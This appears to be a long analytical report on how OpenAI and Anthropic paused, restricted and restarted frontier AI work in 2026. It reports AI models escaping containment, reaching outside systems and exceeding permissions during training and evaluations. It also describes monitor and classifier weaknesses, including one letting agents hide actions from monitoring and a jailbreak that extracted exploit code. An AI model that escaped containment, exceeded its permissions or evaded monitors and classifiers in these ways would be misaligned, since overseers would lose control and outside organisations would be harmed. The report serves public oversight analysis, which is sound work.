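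OpenAI resumed work in stages, starting with safety and alignment research. That order makes sense, although an agent doing safety research can need the same tools and permissions as one doing any other research. OpenAI required stronger isolation for any task that runs model-written code, and applied its strictest rules to Astra and to all cybersecurity work. By 18 August, some of Astra's training met the new standard, but a significant number of tasks were still waiting for staff to move them to more secure systems.

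The most useful change was to how staff respond to alerts. Automated monitors now check a model's internal activity as the model produces each token (a word or part of a word) and refer suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

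In June, staff traced an alert to an evaluation they recognised and let it continue. Under the new rule, recognising the source would no longer be enough reason to do so, but the rule applies only to the most serious alerts, and the June one might not have qualified. In July, agents took most of a day to spread through Hugging Face's systems, so a pause after an hour would have been soon enough to make a difference if the monitors had noticed them at the start. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown.

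The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers, so a company under pressure to save money or time might be tempted to cut it back. OpenAI already requires it only for training and evaluation with tools of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, except that for Astra it requires monitoring of all inference with tools, which would include everyday use by researchers.

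OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve its restart, but did not name those people or teams. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller runs tested the models and safeguards, and set no public standard for how much evidence it would need to restart. On 26 August it wrote that the run was still on hold, and two days later it restarted the run, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

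### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, just over three weeks after that restart, a model in training exploited a configuration error, got limited internet access and reached another company's chatbot. Its environment was supposed to have no outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then suspended other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any inference in which they used tools. This was the year's broadest pause because it also covered the internal use of those models as research agents.

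It was also the quickest. OpenAI later said the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it must have begun on the day of the escape or very soon after. In the summer, the agents had been online for at least 11 days before anyone connected their activity to a serious breach. The comparison depends on OpenAI's dates, and a single agent contacting a chatbot was a simpler case than hundreds of agents working together. Still, the faster response suggests that the new monitoring and the new rules for responders had some effect.

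The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI ended the pause and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research environments. After the Hugging Face incident, it had cut many of the connections that models could use to reach the internet, but kept some for record-keeping and for checking users' identities. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of the remaining services, which showed that OpenAI's August safeguards had left many gaps.

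OpenAI fixed the flaws found in testing, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and barred models in frontier training from the live internet as a condition of the restart. The models train on stored copies of web pages and can communicate only with authorised agents. The company argues that live access is unnecessary for training and most evaluation. It will keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that it did not describe those safeguards.

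According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI's main argument for restarting was that the tests had revealed no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This allows for difficult routes, and for easy ones on which the monitors would catch the agent, so a great deal depends on the monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

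While the pause was still in force, OpenAI published a proposal for making such decisions. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence about a system's risks, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that it cannot yet make the argument as rigorous for AI, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability.

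Under the guidelines, developers should review their training data, penalise models that cheat, and keep records that agents cannot alter. They should also set up alerts that automatically pause a run before it does harm (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside the company or by customers, so a model already working as a research agent could continue without a safety case. OpenAI restarted its own training three days after publishing the proposal. It later cited tests, repairs and better monitoring as its reasons, which might form part of a safety case, but it did not present them as one.

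Around the same time, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Holding back a model before release is easier than withdrawing it afterwards, because no customer depends on it yet. The decision falls within the safety committee's express powers, but it is unclear whether the committee was involved. Shelving the release does not by itself stop staff from using the model for research, where exceeding its permissions could do just as much harm.

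### Anthropic's pauses

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The earliest of these evaluations took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure, a longer delay than OpenAI's. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems.

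In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the sets of tasks and tools on which a model trains) for several weeks. Anthropic chose what to pause by how risky each environment was, whereas OpenAI's September pause covered almost all tool use by its most capable models. Anthropic's approach disrupts less work because safer research can continue. But it requires the company to know in advance which environments are dangerous, and both companies' breaches began in evaluations that staff had believed were contained.

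### Who decides that it is safe to restart

| Pause | Who noticed the problem | What OpenAI stopped | Duration | Terms for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running model | OpenAI, during monitored use | Staff access | Not published | New tests, monitoring of whole sessions, limited access |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | ExploitGym and a family of research models | Nine days to reach the last known version | Separate conditions for each piece of work |
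| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and inference with tools for the most capable models | 11 days | Security repairs and no live internet in training |

In every case, OpenAI itself decided to resume and judged whether its conditions had been met. It has a reasonable argument for doing so, since its staff know the systems best and the company voluntarily accepted what it calls "great cost and delays to frontier research." It also maintains that some problems appear only when a model is in use, so a long pause would delay their discovery.

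Passing OpenAI's own tests has been a poor guide to whether its agents would stay contained after a restart. Agents were back on the internet within a day of the 7 July restart, and a model in training got out of containment in September, after the August restarts. The long-running model has apparently behaved better since its return, but that evidence also comes from OpenAI. None of this shows that the company was careless with the evidence it had.

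Gina Neff, who directs the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge, called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release" and questioned whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight. tbreak reported that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, was "very happy to see this" but thought the details and follow-through would matter. These views are compatible, because a pause can be sincere and useful even if outsiders can't tell whether the company ended it for good reasons.

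Competition makes that judgement harder, because a laboratory that stops alone falls behind rivals that continue. According to Fortune, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that work should begin on tools for laboratories and governments to coordinate such slowdowns. These tools would need to let one laboratory confirm that another had stopped and had not restarted. OpenAI's competitors had to wait until 23 October for the company to announce that it had resumed training on 1 October.

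## What would remain if Anthropic switched off its research agents

OpenAI's pauses lasted days or weeks, too short to show what a developer would lose by giving up its research agents altogether. Anthropic has published enough about its own agents for a rough estimate. If it withdrew all of them and let no AI system write code or run experiments for its next model, research would slow considerably, but nearly everything the agents had already produced would stay in use.

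### How much of the work the agents do

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into the shared code it runs in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains in a footnote that this is a share of lines, and that the remainder includes code generated automatically by ordinary software. Claude's share is therefore probably higher if automatically generated code is excluded. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

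Lines of code are a poor measure of research. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to a comment on a post by Thomas Kwa of METR, if engineers spent half their time coding and nothing could speed up the other half, even instant coding would only double their output. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that Claude also speeds up the rest of the job, or that much of the extra code matters less.

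The R&D Automation Index measures research work more directly. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from Slack and other internal records of July 2026 and arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then rated the level of automation.

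The ratings use a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close direction, while at AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

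Claude both investigated the tasks and rated them, so a tendency to give AI too much credit could affect both steps. The 90% figure matters more for withdrawal, because people would have to find another way to do that work whether Claude had led it or only collaborated.

Anthropic also counted about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. These are running programs, and one employee may direct many of them, so the company would not necessarily need 30,000 people to replace them. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that every action on the platform passes through a monitor before it takes effect, and that the monitor blocks about one action in 47,000. Anthropic could therefore probably use the monitor to stop all those agents at once, but it would have to stop agents on other platforms separately.

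OpenAI's published milestones describe what its systems can do but not how much of the company's work they perform, so they cannot be used to estimate what OpenAI would lose without them. The company reported in September that it had its "research intern" and is aiming for a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In January 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned that evidence on automated AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

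### What a full withdrawal would cost

The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

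These figures give a rough estimate of how much withdrawal would slow Anthropic's progress. If the earlier pace was 1 and the current pace is 2, AI accounts for 80% of the difference. Without it, the pace would fall to 1.2, a drop of 40%, and the progress Anthropic now makes in a year would take about 20 months. If the current pace is instead 1.3, METR's lower figure, the drop would be about 18%, and if it is 3, the drop would be about 53%.

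The calculation assumes that AI's contribution can simply be subtracted and that staff could go straight back to their old ways of working. It also leaves out the help AI was already giving in the earlier period, when Anthropic's staff had chatbots and, from February 2025, Claude Code. Withdrawing every kind of AI assistance would therefore cause a larger loss.

METR's estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmark scores, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The benchmarks also favour tasks whose answers are easy to check. Outsiders cannot settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly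 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of its best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these answers little weight, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier staff survey, and noted that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

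Anthropic's position changed during the autumn. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development more closely. In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the threshold.

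On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it based this on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but the August figure no longer supports the view that Anthropic could give up its agents with little loss.

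### What would stay in place

Code that an agent has made faster stays faster after the agent is switched off. In one routine test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

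Suppose the original code takes 52 minutes to train the small model, and Mythos Preview rewrites it so that training takes about one minute. The improvement is ordinary code in a file, which runs without sending any request to Claude. If Anthropic then switched off Mythos Preview, training would still take about one minute unless someone restored the old code.

Anthropic would lose the agents' next improvement. If it redesigned the small model so that the faster code no longer worked, engineers would have to look for new ways to speed it up by hand. Anthropic cautions that the speedup multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is and does not represent a real-world training speedup. But even a 10% gain would remain after the agents were switched off.

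Anthropic's staff would still know some of the findings even if the company deleted the code. In one incident, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting. Anyone who knows this can avoid the setting without an AI system.

Replacing code already in use would take a great deal of engineering time. At 2024 rates, the typical engineer would need about eight months to write as much code as they merged in one month of spring 2026, and Claude's 80% share of that code would account for more than six of those months. Much of it may not be worth rewriting, but some has become part of the service. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer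 in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Reversing such fixes would make the service worse and would not make the withdrawn agents any safer.

Training data, such as the examples that Claude Sonnet 5 assembled to repair Opus 4.8, is harder still to take back once a model has learned from it. The successor models would remain too. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic was using Claude for most of its research work by then, so all three almost certainly benefited from the agents, though how much is not public. These models could also replace the agents, so if Anthropic withdrew only the older models, it might end up with more capable research agents than before. To prevent this, it would have to bar the successors from research as well. Anthropic has no obvious earlier model to go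 back to, because AI's share of the work grew gradually.

### How dependence grows

The longer people leave work to agents, the harder it becomes for them to do it themselves again. One Anthropic employee said in May 2026 that they had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Anthropic chose these remarks from internal discussions, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

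Anthropic also relies on Claude to check proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. Anthropic found that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. If Anthropic withdrew this reviewer too, engineers would have less help maintaining a large amount of unfamiliar code, when human review is already a bottleneck. Anthropic could exempt the reviewer, but it would then have to keep some Claude models running.

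Staffing may add to the difficulty, because if one engineer and a group of agents do what several people once did, nobody else learns that part of the system. Anthropic writes that each of its engineers and researchers now steers far more work than before. One employee said that colleagues also ask each other for fewer small favours, and regretted the lost collaboration. Such favours are one way people learn enough about a colleague's work to take it over.

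Safety research depends on the agents as well. In an experiment published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The August study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended this approach to ten known faults, and its agents outperformed experienced researchers at reducing deception.

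Anthropic's compute figures also suggest that safety work relies on agents more than other research does. In a sample week in July, safety received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, but about 12% of the computing power used for the AI-driven part. Anthropic acknowledges that compute is an imperfect measure of effort, but a full shutdown would probably take away a larger share of its safety research than of its other research. A developer worried about its agents could argue for keeping them running because it needs them to make the next model safe. Exempting safety research from the shutdown would address that argument, but would leave some agents running.

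### Evidence that Anthropic could still manage without them

Anthropic would find it hardest to do without its research agents if they could do research that people could not direct or judge. They do not seem able to do that yet. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, and less by working fully autonomously.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions to investigate on their own. The questions came from work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) identifies this as the second study from CRUX, a Princeton-based project that tests AI on long, messy tasks because benchmarks favour work that is easy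 to specify and grade. Two research questions are a small sample, and Anthropic has trained stronger models since.

Anthropic tested models' research judgement on 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone down an unproductive path. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic would still have that human judgement if it switched off the agents.

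The advantage may not last. In September, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback loops in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI were not yet self-sustaining. METR later found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident of this. If the agents take over more of the judgement as well as the labour, Anthropic will lose more by withdrawing them.

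Anthropic has begun to accept some delay in developing its models. On 30 November, its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to improve later models. Anthropic had also delayed pre-training, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, this delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic went public that November, so its willingness to delay suggests that it considered the loss acceptable.

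The waiting period is far from a full withdrawal, because older models can continue the same research in the meantime. Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the critic Häggström (2026) supposes that once self-improvement takes off, AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears. Waiting 14 days each time would add only 12 weeks. Even so, the waiting periods would let Anthropic compare its research with and without the newest model, which would show how much withdrawal would slow research more reliably than asking employees how productive they feel.

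## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the limits on its use for AI research

Anthropic chose its 14-day waiting period, but it had much less choice in June 2026, when a US government order led it to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from every customer three days after their launch. The government was worried about hacking, but the withdrawal also cut off anyone using the models for AI research. Earlier that week, researchers had read in the launch documents that Anthropic was weakening Fable 5's help with some of their work without telling users when this happened.

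### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The main difference was Fable 5's classifiers, smaller AI systems that inspect requests and answers. When they detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic expected this to happen in less than 5% of sessions. Anyone who got a request past the classifiers would be using the model that Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners.

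At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees, from using either model. It disabled both models for all customers the same day. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Perez notes that the government has neither published the directive nor stated its legal basis, and cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

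The government cited national security but gave Anthropic no details in the letter. The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the cloud companies that sell access to Anthropic's models. They had used prompts to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to the law firm Steptoe, Axios reported that Amazon warned the White House and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials.

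Anthropic complied but disputed the grounds. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company described the bypass, or "jailbreak", as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic objected to withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow jailbreak, arguing that the same standard applied to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

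Anthropic's later tests support much of this. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that is right, the suspension took almost nothing away from attackers. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and its first statement had mentioned only that vulnerabilities were found, not the exploit code. Officials could also reasonably have worried that the same method would unlock something worse. At launch, Anthropic had disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief testing. These worries more easily justify a pause of a few days for experts to examine the method than the 19 days that the public went without Fable 5.

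Opinion outside the administration did not divide along party lines. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, agreed with the administration and found the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the blanket restriction "highly questionable". A group of security leaders led by Alex Stamos complained in an open letter that the order had taken the best models away from those defending computer systems.

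### Why Anthropic could stop everyone but not some

Because Fable 5 was a hosted model, every request went to servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners, with a key that identified the customer's account. The servers checked whether that account was allowed to use the model. To stop Fable 5, Anthropic only had to block every account's access on the servers. It did not need to find customers' machines or ask customers to cooperate.

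The shutdown ended access without retiring or deleting anything, so the company could reverse it. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and customers could try running their agents on those.

Anthropic could not apply the order only to the people it named, because the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Under US export rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Steptoe explains that this "deemed export" rule is why blocking requests from abroad would not have been enough. An internet address roughly shows where a request came from, and a payment card shows where someone banks, but neither reveals citizenship. Nationality is even harder to check for business accounts, since one key may serve a whole department and the programs it runs.

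Anthropic could have continued serving foreign users only by getting export licences that covered all of them, which was not feasible at an hour's notice. With more time, it might have asked users for passports and continued serving Americans, though this would have reduced users' privacy. Steptoe suggests that global firms may now have to sort their staff by citizenship to decide who can use which tools. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality.

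The directive also affected Anthropic's own research, because it covered foreign employees. Anthropic described the shutdown only in terms of customers and users. It did not say whether its American staff kept using the models, though the order's wording would have let them. A government can therefore end public access to a hosted model while some of the developer's own research agents keep running on it.

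### The terms of the return

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first, probably because it had few users and both the government and Anthropic already knew them. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the negotiations with "significant progress" and noted Anthropic's commitment to work on standards for security assessments. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms worldwide on 1 July, and to the cloud partners' platforms soon afterwards.

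In exchange, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and within days users complained that the model had got worse. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That account makes the original order look harder to justify, although the Center has an interest in good relations with the companies it tests.

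Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic describes some of these promises as continuing existing work, so it is unclear which ones the government demanded.

Perez values the staged, evidence-based return of Anthropic's models because existing legal provisions for stopping AI barely cover restarting it. But the evidence was narrow. Blocking one technique 99% of the time closes only one route past the classifiers, and Anthropic itself thinks no developer can close them all. The company has begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn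 it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would have scored very low for added capability, and a shared scale might have settled that argument before the shutdown.

The suspension did less to restrict access to equivalent systems. OpenAI delayed its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, though according to Perez it did so under protest. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 remained available throughout, so anyone who needed only the abilities shown in Amazon's report could have found them elsewhere. Those who needed Fable 5's greater ability to keep working on long tasks probably had to wait.

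### Hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5 launched with restrictions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and "frontier LLM development", which means building the most advanced language models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, gives as examples of this development the software that prepares and runs a model's first stage of training, the infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic said the restriction on frontier LLM development should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

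Under the other restrictions, Anthropic sent requests to Opus 4.8 and told the user. Here, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic made its answers worse without telling the user. The original text, quoted by Willison (2026), lists three methods Anthropic could use: rewriting the user's prompt before the model received it; steering vectors, which push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction while it is running; and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which retrains the model by changing only a small number of weights. Anthropic expected these measures to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

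Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers who might have weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models, and it reasoned that a technical barrier would also stop those most willing to break the terms. The system card also mentions the risk that a misaligned model might sabotage research inside another company, where Anthropic could not watch it closely. Discouraging rivals from using Fable 5 for serious research reduces that risk too.

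These reasons would have been more persuasive if the model had been close to automating research. According to the same system card, Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. METR, which tested the model before release, thought it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The concern still had some basis, because the model could do a lot of engineering for a rival. Anthropic admitted it was uncertain how serious the risk was.

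Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Goldman (2026) collected several reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the argument that safety was an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

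Howard's objection applies to disclosed restrictions as much as to hidden ones, and Anthropic has no good answer to it. If the danger is faster AI development, the company's own research agents add to that danger. Anthropic can reply only that it is more careful than its rivals, a claim outsiders have limited means of checking.

Secrecy would also have damaged research. If an experiment that Fable 5 had helped design failed, the scientist could not have known whether the idea or the advice was bad. An outside evaluator measuring how well AI can do AI research might have underestimated the model, and governments would have had worse evidence about the ability that worried Anthropic.

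Anthropic changed the policy within about a day. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman on 10 June. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation of why it had hidden the restriction. Users can probe a visible restriction by trying different wordings until one gets through, so a visible classifier has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, and Anthropic could launch it quickly with few false alarms. Under the new policy, the service sends a flagged request to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Programs that connect directly to the model receive a refusal with a reason. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction on AI development.

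A restriction of this kind is still in force. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the restriction as covering a narrow set of tasks, such as distributed training, chip design and low-level code for certain unusual chips.

How much a blocked researcher loses depends on how much worse the substitute model is. In June, Anthropic reran its test of speeding up the training of a small language model, after fixing a hardware inconsistency that had distorted earlier results. Mythos 5 made the code about 70 times as fast, and Opus 4.8 about 33 times. But Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of follow-up improvements, judging the result good enough. Its best attempts came close to the best from the previous version, Opus 4.7, which averaged 51 times, so a scaffold that made Opus 4.8 keep trying might recover some of the difference. Opus 4.8 also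 did all the engineering in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, so a researcher whom Anthropic sends back to it still has a useful research agent.

### How a provider can control research use

A company that wants to run a hosted model as a research agent against the developer's wishes first faces checks when it opens an account. The provider can ask for a payment card, company documents or a passport, and can refuse customers from certain countries. Anthropic, for example, does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. But a reseller with valid accounts can pass along the company's requests with those of its other customers. Even a perfect identity check would not reveal what a customer plans to do with the model.

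The provider next decides which models the account can use and with what restrictions. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 to vetted cybersecurity partners. At launch, it also planned a programme to let selected biologists use Fable 5 without its biology restrictions but with its cybersecurity ones. It announced no such programme for AI researchers, which would be awkward to run because many of the people best qualified for full access work for Anthropic's competitors. Tiered access also relies on the approved organisations to prevent misuse, and any of them might have a dishonest employee or have a key stolen.

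Once the account is open, classifiers inspect its requests. In Claude Opus 5, a later model, a probe examines the model's internal activity on every request and passes suspicious cybersecurity cases to another check, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. For Fable 5, Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past the boundary would still be far from anything dangerous.

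That margin is much harder to set for AI research, because the work looks like ordinary programming and nearly every step in building a language model has an innocent use. Code that divides a calculation among a thousand processors can train a frontier model or forecast the weather. A determined team can also split a training system into pieces, asking separately for a faster way to read files and a program that restarts failed jobs, and neither request would look suspicious. At least some cybersecurity requests are plainly malicious, yet Amazon's researchers got past the cybersecurity classifiers with a request that resembled routine maintenance.

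Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* acknowledges that harmless machine learning work can also trigger the restriction on frontier development. The Fable 5 classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an agent might lose access to Fable 5 halfway through a task because of a document it opened. Anthropic says false alarms in this category are rare. It originally estimated that the restriction would affect 0.03% of traffic, but that figure does not measure how much frontier research the restriction would miss.

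A provider can enforce usage limits without understanding the customer's work. But a cap on requests would slow a large software project as much as a research agent, and a customer can get around it by opening more accounts. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic let many subscribers use up to half of their weekly allowance on it, but it set this limit to ration scarce capacity and sold extra use. Anthropic also charges for most requests that it refuses because it classifies them as frontier development, even when the model has produced nothing. This makes it more expensive to test thousands of wordings against the classifier, but honest researchers who trigger it by accident also pay.

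The provider's last resort is to close the account. To help it find accounts to close, Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, including traffic through cloud partners, and looks for patterns that can't be seen in a single request. But a customer who loses an account may open another under a different name the same day.

### Distillation

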